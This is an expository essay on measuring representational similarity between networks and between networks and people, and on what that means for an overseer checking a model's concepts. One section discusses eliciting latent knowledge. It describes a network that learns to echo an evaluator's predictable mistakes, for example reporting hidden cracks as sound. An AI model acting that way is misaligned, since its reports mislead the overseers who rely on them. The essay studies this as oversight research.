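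Koepke and colleagues then compared several scores on photographs with known categories and detailed captions. Two vision networks from different families had an RSA score of about 0.82. Agreement between vision and language networks was 83–92% of the agreement between vision networks when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA over all pairs. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. Agreement by RSA was 0.75 with only those three directions and 0.55 with all directions included. Networks of the same kind agreed on the finer structure, so the smaller directions were not just noise. CKA was high because a few large directions matched, much as in the deletion example.

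Whether agreement still increases as language models improve depends on the captions and on how capability is measured. Koepke and colleagues tested newer models on the Wikipedia set. When capability was measured by benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the trend fitted to older models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than the newer models' average overlap did, which suggests that the increase has levelled off. When capability was measured by benchmarks closer to predicting text, the trend partly continued.

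Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that poor captions hid the trend. They compared 21 language models with a recent vision network. On the short, noisy Wikipedia captions, overlap correlated at 0.46 with scores on a broad knowledge test. On photographs with careful human descriptions, the correlation was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after they cut the descriptions to about a tenth of their length. Overlap did not correlate significantly with skill at arithmetic problems, so it seems to go with knowledge of the world more than with general ability.

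With the better captions, vision and language networks overlapped by more than 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for networks trained on the same kind of data. The vision and language networks overlapped more than the two halves of CLIP did, although CLIP was trained to match images with captions. The shared structure on the Wikipedia set fit into about 100 dimensions, while the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120.

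These results and those of Koepke and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so their trend concerns the same coarse level of agreement. Koepke and colleagues also found that richer captions help, but that the benefit levels off at 100–250 words and a gap remains. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), however, allowed several captions per image and several images per caption, and reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that people also make. The evidence so far supports convergence on broad categories but leaves convergence on fine distinctions doubtful.

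### What a high score implies about one concept

If the linear CKA between two representations is exactly 1, their tables of dot products are the same apart from scale, so one representation is a rotation and uniform scaling of the other. An overseer could then be sure that any concept a linear classifier can read from one can also be read from the other. This guarantee weakens very quickly as CKA falls below 1.

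Suppose the concept lies along one principal component of the first network, with variance v, and let s be v² divided by the sum of the squared variances of all that network's components. If nothing in the second network correlates with that component, CKA can be at most √(1 − s). If CKA is higher than this, something in the second network correlates with the concept, though perhaps not enough to recover it.

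With eleven equally strong directions, s is 1/11, so a network could lack one of them and still reach a CKA of 0.953. In the earlier example, the faint crack direction could be missing even with a score of 0.99999. An overseer also rarely knows how much variance a concept has, and the concept may not lie along a principal component.

Neighbour overlap gives no better guarantee. In the same example, cracks had almost no effect on which parts were neighbours, so about half of a cracked part's neighbours would be sound. Two networks could give every part the same neighbours even if only one of them represented cracks. Given the results on vision and language, we might expect two networks to both distinguish a machine part from an animal, but not necessarily a hairline crack from a tool mark. Most of an inspector's concepts are fine distinctions like the one between a crack and a tool mark.

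A low score doesn't prove that a concept is missing either. Suppose the overseer treats the inspector's verdicts as a one-column representation, with 1 for cracked and −1 for sound, and compares it with the network that has the faint crack direction. The covariance between the verdict and that direction is 0.1, so CKA is 0.1²/√10.0001, or about 0.003. Yet a linear classifier can predict every verdict correctly from the same activations.

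## When equal predictions imply equal representations

A similarity score compares two representations directly, whereas identifiability theory studies what a network's predictions imply about its representation. A statistical model is *identifiable* if only one setting of its parameters can produce a given distribution of predictions. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense, since swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the predictions. Researchers therefore look for a weaker property, that the predictions determine the representation up to a stated class of transformations. Invertible linear maps are a useful class for an overseer, because they preserve whatever information a linear classifier can extract.

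### The linear result

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a result of this kind for networks of a common form. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x), its *embedding*, and has a vector g(y), the *unembedding*, for each possible output y. The dot product of the two determines the probability of y:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summed over all possible outputs y′

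Many image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2, whose outputs are *tokens* (words and pieces of words). In both cases, f(x) is the layer just before the output.

Suppose each vector contains M numbers. The *diversity condition* requires M pairs of outputs whose differences in unembedding are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This takes at least M + 1 outputs. If two networks meet the condition for the same pairs and give every output the same probability on every input, an invertible linear map connects their embeddings. The proof has four steps:

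1. Take two outputs, such as "crack" and "sound". Both networks give them the same probabilities, so they also give the same ratio p(crack|x)/p(sound|x).
2. The sum in the denominator cancels from the ratio. Taking logarithms leaves [g(crack) − g(sound)]·f(x) = [g′(crack) − g′(sound)]·f′(x), where the primes mark the second network.
3. Repeat this for M pairs and make the differences the columns of two matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
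4. By the diversity condition, both matrices are invertible, so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x). The matrix in front of f(x) is the same for every input.

For example, let M be 2 and let the outputs be "crack", "scratch" and "sound". Their unembeddings are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) in the first network and (1, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 0) in the second. If both networks give a photograph probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, its embedding must be (1.79, 1.10) in the first network and (1.24, 0.55) in the second. For every photograph, subtracting half the second number from the first and then halving the second number converts the first network's embedding into the second network's.

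Networks that meet these conditions are never real alternatives in Quine's sense, because a linear map always translates between them. GPT-2 has more than enough outputs, since it chooses between about 50,000 tokens and its embeddings have roughly a thousand numbers. But the conditions exclude many networks that an overseer might want to check. A network that outputs only "cracked" or "sound" has one difference vector, so equal predictions fix one direction of a thousand-number embedding and leave the other 999 free.

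The theorem also covers only the last layer, so it is consistent with the example of the two networks that draw the same skull from very different internal parts. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to earlier layers, with a guarantee that depends on how much the remaining layers stretch or shrink distances between representations. Layers that discard detail shrink some distances to zero, so the guarantee is weakest for the detail they discard.

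Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained networks approach the linear relation. In a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional embeddings, the mean canonical correlation between two networks rose to its maximum during training. On small photographs, the correlation increased with the amount of data and network size. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found much higher correlations in the last layer than in three earlier layers, as the theory suggests. However, the four models make different predictions and have embeddings of different sizes, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

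### When predictions are only close

Separately trained networks almost never make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) proves that a small KL divergence between two networks' predictions doesn't guarantee that their representations are similar. Natural latents fail similarly under tiny mixtures.

The problem comes from the logarithms in step 2. The embedding depends on the log probabilities of unlikely outputs as much as those of likely outputs, whereas KL divergence weights each output by its probability. Suppose one network gives an output a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion. The logarithms differ by about 20 bits, but this difference adds only about 0.00002 bits to the KL divergence.

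The counterexample rearranges the labels. Here is a small version with four labels and two-number embeddings:

| Photograph shows | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crack | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Scratch | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Rust | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Nothing wrong | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Each label's unembedding points in the same direction as the embedding of its photographs but is ρ times as long. With ρ = 10, both networks give the correct label a probability of 99.99%, and the KL divergence between them is 0.0007 bits. As ρ increases, the divergence approaches zero while the embeddings stay the same.

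No linear map turns the first set of embeddings into the second, because a linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite. Cracks and rust are opposite each other in the first network but at right angles in the second. If the overseer wants to detect mechanical damage, which covers cracks and scratches, a linear classifier can do so from the first network's embeddings, where the two numbers add up to 1 for mechanical damage and −1 for everything else. In the second network, no linear classifier gets more than three of the four kinds of photograph right, although both networks label every photograph correctly.

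In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the unembeddings from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.887 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings never rose above 0.001.

They also found a milder case in trained networks. Two copies of an image classifier with two-number embeddings had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. One copy placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. The KL divergence between the copies was about 1.1, so their predictions also differed noticeably. The experiment therefore shows that networks with similar losses can have different representations, but it doesn't show that networks with nearly identical predictions differ this way in practice. Two-number embeddings also crowd the classes together in a way that larger networks can avoid.

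### Distances that restore the guarantee

Networks with close predictions are guaranteed to have similar embeddings if we measure closeness in log probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues define a *log-likelihood variance distance* for this purpose. For each output, they rescale the log probabilities by how much they vary across inputs, then measure how much the difference between the two networks' rescaled values varies. They make a similar comparison for each input across outputs, and the distance is the largest of all these values. If it is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the embeddings, after a suitable linear change of coordinates, is at most 2Mε, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

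The bound is loose. For two-number embeddings, it is informative only if ε is below 0.25, and the distance between the two image classifiers was about 1.55. For embeddings of 1,000 numbers, ε would have to be below 0.0005. The distance was still a useful indicator in experiments on a simple classification task. As Nielsen and colleagues widened the networks from 16 to 256 neurons, the average distance fell and the representations became more alike, even where the distance was too large for the bound to be informative.

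*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler distance. *Logits* are the dot products f(x)·g(y), shifted to average zero for each input. The *logit distance* is the square root of the average squared distance between the two networks' logits. In the four-label example, it is 14.1 when ρ is 10 and keeps growing with ρ, so it detects the difference that KL divergence misses. A small logit distance guarantees a high mean canonical correlation if the logits vary enough in every direction of the embedding. The guarantee is weaker when the logits vary little in some direction, such as one that barely separates cracked parts from sound ones.

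KL divergence limits the logit distance if neither network gives any output a probability below some τ > 0. A similar but weaker limit holds if only one of the networks meets this condition. If both do and τ is below one third, then, with KL divergence in natural units:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front is at least 23 million. The KL divergence would have to be extremely small for this to help.

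This matters for *distillation*, in which developers train a student network to imitate a teacher, usually by minimizing KL divergence. On images with labelled attributes, Nielsen and colleagues found that such a student lost much of the attribute information that linear classifiers could read from the teacher. A student trained to match the teacher's logits kept more of it. An overseer who has validated a linear monitor on the teacher can't assume that the same concepts remain readable in a student with similar predictions.

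### Recovering the variables behind the data

Another group of theorems compares a network with the variables that generated its data. If training always recovered those variables, any two networks trained this way would share them.

In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) obtain such a result by comparing classes. In their example, pictures of sharks depend on the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while pictures of turtles depend on "ocean" and "shell". The method is given the class of each picture but not its concepts. For any two classes, the learned variables for the concepts unique to one class don't depend on any concept of the other. Comparing sharks with turtles therefore separates "predator" and "sleek body" from "ocean" and "shell", but not from each other. With enough variety among the classes, every concept that depends on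 class gets its own variable, up to a relabelling of its values.

The theorem allows the concepts to combine into a picture in almost any smooth way, as long as the picture determines them. But the learned model must exactly match the distribution of pictures in each class, and it must use no more links between classes and concepts than the real process does. The concepts must also be independent within each class. Zheng and colleagues argue that "wings" and "feathers" are related overall but independent once we know that the animal is a bird. This assumption often fails in a factory, because longer cracks tend to be deeper even among parts of one type. Zheng and colleagues report supporting results from simulations and five real datasets, and they prove that some concepts remain identifiable when the classes aren't varied enough to identify them all.

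*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) does not rely on class labels. LeJEPA is a joint-embedding predictive architecture that learns from pairs of related views, such as two frames of a video. Training brings the two views' representations together and keeps the overall distribution of representations Gaussian, which stops the network from giving every input the same representation.

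Klindt and colleagues assume that the world consists of n independent Gaussian latents z, and that an unknown process turns them into images without losing information. The second view has the latents

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is the correlation between the views. If the representation has exactly n numbers, the best solution is a rotation or reflection of the true latents.

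The proof splits each number in the representation into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. Between the two views, the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, the correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes the representations of the two views match less well, which training penalizes.

When training only approximately succeeds, the guarantee weakens gradually. Let δ be how far the mismatch between views exceeds its minimum, and ε how far the representation's covariance matrix is from the ideal. For some rotation or reflection, the average squared error in recovering the latents is at most:

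D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With two latents, ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.12, compared with a total variance of 2. Raising ρ to 0.99 with the same δ and ε increases the bound to 1.83, which guarantees almost nothing, because nonlinear distortion incurs only a slight penalty when the views nearly coincide.

In simulations that met the assumptions, linear readouts recovered more than 99.9% of the variance of up to 1,024 latents. Klindt and colleagues then used images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian, a linear readout recovered up to 95% of their variance. On the arm's actual movements, the joint angles linearly explained at most half of the variance in the representation, although a readout could recover up to 87% of the variance of a single joint's angle. These movements broke several assumptions at once,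 so the test doesn't show which one matters most. In theory, though, among worlds with independent latents, a stable distribution and additive noise, the linear guarantee holds only if the latents are Gaussian.

### From two networks to a network and a person

The linear theorem applies to two systems of the same mathematical form, and nobody has shown that a person has that form. For an inspector, this would mean having a vector f(x) whose dot products determine their verdicts. Researchers can fit a network to people's choices, as Binz and colleagues did with Centaur, but the theorem would then apply to the model and the fitted network. They would still have to assume that the fitted network's representations match the person's.

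Even if the inspector had the right form, their predictions would differ from the model's, and the approximate guarantees depend on the probabilities of very unlikely outputs. Distinguishing one in a million from one in a trillion by counting verdicts would take millions of verdicts on similar photographs. An inspector who only says "cracked" or "sound" also gives far too few outputs to meet the diversity condition.

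The theorems about the world's variables offer a less direct route. Suppose the inspector calls a part cracked when the crack is longer than 2 mm, and crack length is one of the latents that a network recovers up to a rotation. A linear classifier could then recover the inspector's concept from the network. The overseer would still need labelled examples to find the right direction, because a rotation can mix crack length with brightness. The theorems also can't show that the inspector's concept is a simple function of those latents.

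### Training a network to report what it knows

The overseer might avoid comparing representations by training the network to answer questions honestly. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. It is hardest when the network knows something that the overseer can't observe.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe the situation with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of which variables affect which others, including the network's answer and its reward. The network receives information and a question about a variable Y, such as whether a part is cracked. An evaluator rewards the answer if it matches the evaluator's best guess. An answer is *truthful* if it gives the actual value of Y, and *honest* if it gives the value that is most probable under the network's model of the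 world. For a sufficiently capable network with enough information, truthful and honest answers coincide under certain conditions on the environment.

If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the network can learn to predict, the network earns the most reward by repeating them. Under similar conditions, every network that maximizes reward is an *evaluation simulator*, which reports what the evaluator would conclude.

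The main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Suppose the evaluator is an inspector who sees only photographs of parts, while the networks being trained also receive X-rays. In training, every crack is visible in the photographs. One network learns to report cracks, and another learns to report what the inspector would say. They give the same answers throughout training, so both earn the maximum reward. Later, paint covers some cracks, and the second network reports those parts as sound. A training strategy that does not distinguish between networks that perform optimally in training may therefore produce the dishonest one.

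This result is narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The theorem assumes that training is indifferent between networks that earn equal rewards, but a training process can still favour one of them. If gradient descent reached honest reporting more readily because it was simpler, training might produce it reliably. The theorem also gives no estimate of how likely the dishonest outcome is. Its conclusion follows almost immediately from indifference, so the practical question is whether real training methods are indifferent. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on interpretability, which could distinguish the two networks by their internals.

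An overseer could also avoid the theorem's conclusion by training on every kind of situation in which the evaluator would err and correcting the feedback there. But the overseer would need to know all of the evaluator's weaknesses in advance and have another way to find the right answers. Other assumptions make the problem easier than it really is, namely that the evaluator's best guesses come from a correct model of the world and that every question refers unambiguously to one variable.

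Friedl and colleagues' most important assumption is that the network and its developers divide the world into the same variables. The dishonest network in the example has the inspector's concept of a crack and could report cracks correctly, so sharing a concept doesn't guarantee honest answers about it. Without the assumption of shared variables, even the definition of honesty is in doubt, because a question about cracks may not correspond to anything in the network's model of the world.

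## Comparing models with human similarity judgments

Psychologists infer a person's representations from behaviour because nobody can record them directly. They ask people which objects are most alike, find vectors that would explain the answers, and compare these vectors with ones obtained from a network in the same way.

### The odd-one-out task

In the *odd-one-out task*, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. A participant who picks the car judges the suit and the flamingo to be the most similar pair. If a penguin replaced the car, the suit would probably be the odd one out. The similarity of two objects is how often people keep them together, averaged over many third objects.

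Most studies of this kind use THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects, which can be grouped into 1.06 billion triplets. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports 5.5 million answers from online workers. The researchers discarded about 15% of them because workers answered too fast, repeated a pattern or gave inconsistent ages. This left 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, enough for 0.44% of the triplets.

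To fill in the rest, researchers fit an embedding that gives each object i a vector xᵢ. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) introduced the standard method, which allows no negative numbers in the vectors. In a triplet of objects i, j and k, the probability that people keep i and j together is:

P(i,j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

The method looks for vectors that make the recorded choices probable, with a penalty that drives most of the numbers to zero.

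Suppose the first number measures how cracked a part looks and the second how rusty. Part A is (2, 0), part B is (1, 1) and part C is (0, 1). The dot products are 2 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and 0 for A and C. People should therefore pick C as the odd one out 67% of the time, A 24% and B 9%.

Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether "cracked" and "rusty" are the right axes. Rotating by 45 degrees would turn C into (−0.71, 0.71), which the ban on negative numbers excludes. So the individual dimensions depend partly on the method's assumptions. People then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest values. The embedding of the human THINGS data has 66 dimensions, including "animal-related" and "red".

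### The noise ceiling

People often disagree about which of three objects is the odd one out, so no model can match every answer. The *noise ceiling* is the best score any model could reach. Suppose people split 80–15–5 on one triplet and 40–35–25 on another. A model that always gives the most popular answer matches 80% of people on the first and 40% on the second, so the ceiling is the average, 60%. For THINGS, the ceiling is about 67%, and guessing gives 33%. The human embedding predicts 64.1% of new choices, which is 95% of the ceiling.

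Estimating the ceiling requires many answers to each triplet. If everyone answered at random, the true ceiling would be 33%, but with only five answers per triplet, the most common answer would account for 56% of them on average.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) had five answers per triplet and avoided this problem by checking how often one held-out person agreed with the majority of the other four. This measures how well people agree with one another, but it isn't a ceiling for the network's score, because they score the network against the majority of all five.

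Suppose that on every triplet, 70% of people choose the most popular answer and 15% choose each of the other two. If we break ties at random, one person agrees with the majority of four others about 62% of the time. A network that always gives the most popular answer agrees with the majority of five about 89% of the time. A network can therefore score above the human figure of 62% and still be far from the best possible score.

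### Training vision networks on human judgments

We can give a vision network the same test. We compute the dot products between its representations of the three images, find the most similar pair and count the remaining image as the odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a network's size and architecture had almost no effect on its agreement with people, while its training data and objective mattered much more.

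As with CKA, a low score doesn't mean the network lacks the relevant information. In the 2025 study, SigLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, agreed with 44.2% of human choices on THINGS. Muttenthaler and colleagues then used human choices to learn a linear map, plus a constant shift, and applied it to SigLIP's representations. Agreement rose to 61.7%, although the map could only reweight and combine what SigLIP already represented about each image.

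They used the adjusted SigLIP as a teacher for other networks:

1. They grouped about 1.3 million images into 500 clusters.
2. They drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the probability that the teacher gave to each pair.
3. They trained the other networks to reproduce these probabilities, with KL divergence as the error and a penalty for moving far from the original weights.

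To test the result, they collected new judgments from 473 people on three kinds of triplet.

| Images in the triplet | Networks before | Networks after | One person against four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | up to 94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains were on triplets with three different categories, where an ordinary image classifier had scored barely above chance. That classifier had placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the extra training, it placed them near other animals. The networks' uncertainty also became more human, as its correlation with people's response times on these triplets rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

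An inspector's distinctions are more like those in the second row, where all three images come from one category. The best network scored 63% on these both before and after training, while the other networks mostly caught up with it.

The gains extended to other image collections and to people's numerical ratings of similarity, so the networks hadn't just memorized the THINGS objects. In tests with a single labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. Two general-purpose multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision networks did before the extra training, but clearly worse than those networks did after it. Google has since replaced both models, so the comparison doesn't show how its current models would perform.

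### Which dimensions people and models share

An agreement score doesn't show what the agreement is based on. So in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) fitted separate embeddings to people's choices and to those of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They computed 20 million choices for the network over 24,102 images of the THINGS objects. They found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

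The similarities between objects in the two embeddings had a correlation of 0.55. The best-matched pairs of dimensions reached 0.80, and the rest declined gradually. Raters who didn't know which embedding a dimension came from judged most of the human dimensions to be semantic, such as "food-related". More of the network's dimensions were visual, such as "round", or a mixture of both. Four other networks showed the same bias, although it was smaller in CLIP, which had learned from captions.

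Even the network dimensions that seemed to match human ones differed from them in content. The network's animal dimension was low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. Heat maps and artificially generated images had suggested that the network's dimensions were coherent, and only the comparison with people revealed the mismatch. An overseer who checked the animal dimension with those tools alone could have concluded that the network shared their concept of an animal.

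Du and colleagues applied the method to two general-purpose models, giving them the same 4.7 million triplets as the human participants. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures of the objects, and GPT-3.5 received a short description of each one. Each embedding had 66 dimensions.

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices predicted by the embedding | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
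| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that match a human one | 31 | 42 | – |

The first row shows how well each embedding predicts the choices of the system it came from, so the similar values for Gemini and people don't mean that they made similar choices. The ceilings aren't comparable either, because the models' ceilings reflect how consistently one system answered the same prompt, whereas the human ceiling reflects how far different people agree. Du and colleagues also set a lenient standard for a match. They required a correlation above 0.4, so one dimension may account for as little as 16% of the variance in the other.

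All three systems had dimensions for animals, food and electronics. Only people had dimensions for red, white and black, while the models had narrower ones for vegetables, headwear and livestock. GPT-3.5 unsurprisingly lacked the colours, since its descriptions often didn't mention them. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap when comparing language models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. But Gemini was given the pictures and still lacked dimensions for specific colours.

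Both of these models are long out of date. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) looks for dimensions that recur across 162 vision models. The recurring ones capture high-level properties of objects and appear across different architectures, objectives and training data, so VGG-16's visual bias is a poor guide to what vision models have in common. In this study, models with more of these dimensions better predict activity in a macaque brain area involved in recognizing objects (a correlation of 0.74) and align better with human behaviour.

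In the same study, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna described 1,059 of the dimensions from grids of example images. Language models then scored the descriptions, and the researchers used the scores to label each dimension as semantic, visual, both or neither. These labels agreed with the majority of human raters for only 52% of the dimensions. The comparison tests whether current models find the same common feature in a set of images as people do, which is a different task from judging similarity. The low agreement suggests that an overseer shouldn't yet let a model name dimensions without checking the names.

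### Categories, compression and typicality

Language models can also be compared with people by how they divide things into categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from three classic experiments, two by Eleanor Rosch (1973, 1975) and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978). The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category. An orange, for example, is a more typical fruit than a squash.

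The researchers took embeddings of these words from more than 40 language models with up to 72 billion parameters. They needed access to the models' internals, so they could not include closed models such as GPT-5. They then used k-means, a standard clustering procedure, to divide each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. In the models' best layers, the clusters' agreement with the human categories was about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60.

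Agreement within categories was much weaker. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with human typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The embeddings came from the input layer, before the model had processed the word in context. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) instead derived representations from language models as they inferred concepts from context, and found that these predicted human judgments well. The weak correlations may therefore reflect the use of input-layer embeddings as much as what the models represent.

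Their main claim concerns a trade-off between compression and detail. For a grouping C of the items X, they compute:

ℒ = I(X;C) + β × distortion

The first term is the mutual information between item and category. For n items in groups of sizes n_c, it equals log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c. The distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. Broad categories reduce the first term but usually increase the distortion. Shani and colleagues set β to 1 and found that the models' clusters always had a lower ℒ than the human categories. They concluded that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance.

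However, k-means has a built-in advantage because it chooses its clusters to minimize distortion. Suppose an embedding places five animals on a line, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, bat at 2, cow at 8 and horse at 9.

| Grouping | Bits | Distortion | ℒ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, sparrow / bat, cow, horse | 0.97 | 5.83 | 6.80 |
| Robin, sparrow, bat / cow, horse | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.47 |

The first grouping separates birds from mammals and scores worse only because the embedding puts the bat near the birds. K-means would choose the second. The lower ℒ shows that k-means grouped nearby points, as it would in any embedding, including one fitted to human similarity judgments. The formula also adds bits to squared distances, so the result depends on the embedding's scale. If we divide all the distances by ten, the best grouping puts all five animals in one category. This criticism doesn't affect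 the agreement and typicality results, which don't depend on ℒ.

### The same choices for different reasons

Mahner and colleagues also tested which dimensions each choice depended on by removing one dimension at a time and measuring how much the probability of the choice changed. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and VGG-16 chose the same object even though their choices depended most on very different dimensions.

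In the factory, suppose the inspector groups parts by cracks and the model groups them by dark lines, and the two properties coincide on 96% of parts. When the inspector sees exactly one part in a triplet that differs from the other two, the model chooses the same part whenever the properties coincide on all three, which happens in 0.96³, or 88%, of cases. The model would therefore get an excellent score in any of these experiments without having a concept of a crack.

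An overseer could distinguish the two explanations with triplets chosen for that purpose. For example, one part could have a crack with a dark line, another a crack too fine to show a line, and the third only a pen stroke. The inspector would pick the part with the pen stroke as the odd one out, while the model would pick the part with the fine crack. Random triplets rarely contain such combinations, so collecting more random triplets is inefficient. The overseer also has to think of the rival feature before testing for it.

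A model's answers may not match its own representations. Du and colleagues derived two sets of similarities for the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, one from its answers and one from its internal image features. The answer-based similarities correlated with human similarities at 0.70, the feature-based ones at 0.42, and the two sets with each other at 0.38. The features came from the part of the model that processes images, so later layers may account for the difference. The layer that best matches human judgments also varies between networks. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found the best match in the final layer for convolutional networks but in the middle layers for some other networks trained on images and text.

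Agreement across several tasks is less likely to be accidental than agreement on one. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated how 30 concepts relate to one another, once from lists of their features and once from similarity judgments. The two estimates agreed for people but not for the language models of the time.

### The average person and the individual overseer

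The human embedding describes the participants as a group rather than any individual. The 12,340 participants gave an average of about 380 answers each, far too few to place 1,854 objects for any one person. All were right-handed and most probably spoke English. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that representations may vary systematically between individuals and cultures.

Averaging can make firm disagreement look like uncertainty. In the earlier example, part A is cracked, C is rusty and B is both. If 60% of inspectors always sort by cracks and pick C, while 40% always sort by rust and pick A, the group's answers split 60–40 even though no inspector is in doubt. A model that always picks C matches 60% of the answers, which is the noise ceiling, so it looks perfect, but it would never match the answers of an overseer who sorts by rust.

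The noise ceiling counts both differences between people and one person's changes of mind as noise. Showing the same triplet to the same person twice would separate the two, because people who consistently disagree with each other would each repeat their own answer. A network trained on pooled judgments learns the group's average judgment. The teacher model, SigLIP, learned to imitate the THINGS participants as a group, and its students then learned from it. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) likewise uses dimensions fitted to pooled human choices as the standard for multimodal models.

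Measuring the overseer directly may be practical for a small set of objects. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, 18 people gave 3,600 similarity judgments on 30 words, about ten times the estimated minimum for placing the words in three dimensions. By that estimate, one inspector would need about 360 judgments for a rough map of 30 parts. Participants in the 2025 vision study answered about 330 triplets in a 45-minute session, so this would take less than an hour. Three dimensions may be too few to capture an expert's distinctions, and the inspector would have to spend some of the time on repeated triplets and on triplets that contrast cracks with dark lines.

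## Matching a model's features to named human concepts

The odd-one-out task yields dimensions that people name only afterwards. An overseer who already has named concepts, such as "cracked" and "rusty", can start from the names and look for the parts of the model that match them. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but the variable it uses may also represent other things.

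### Turning one knob at a time

Marconato, Passerini and Teso define what it takes for a name to fit. They imagine a person with one knob for each of their concepts. Turning a knob changes that property of the world, such as the length of a crack, and nothing else. The person watches the model's variables, and if one of them moves in a way they can anticipate, they give it the concept's name. This *name-transfer game* works if the model is *aligned* with the person, which means that every concept has at least one model variable M of its own, with

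M = μ(G, N)

Here G is the concept and N is independent noise. As G increases, the average value of M must either always rise or always fall. A concept may have several variables, such as temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

The definition is causal, so correlations between concepts don't matter. If damp storage causes both cracks and rust, a variable that responds only to cracks will still help predict rust. It passes the test because adding rust to a part doesn't change the variable's value.

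Marconato and colleagues prove that responding to only one concept is equivalent to *disentanglement*, a property that researchers often treat as a sign of interpretability. Alignment is stricter because of the condition on μ. Suppose a variable codes crack lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 mm as 3, 1, 4 and 2. It is disentangled, and it would pass every exact test of shared information because the length and the code determine each other. But someone who steadily increased the crack length couldn't anticipate how the variable would change next.

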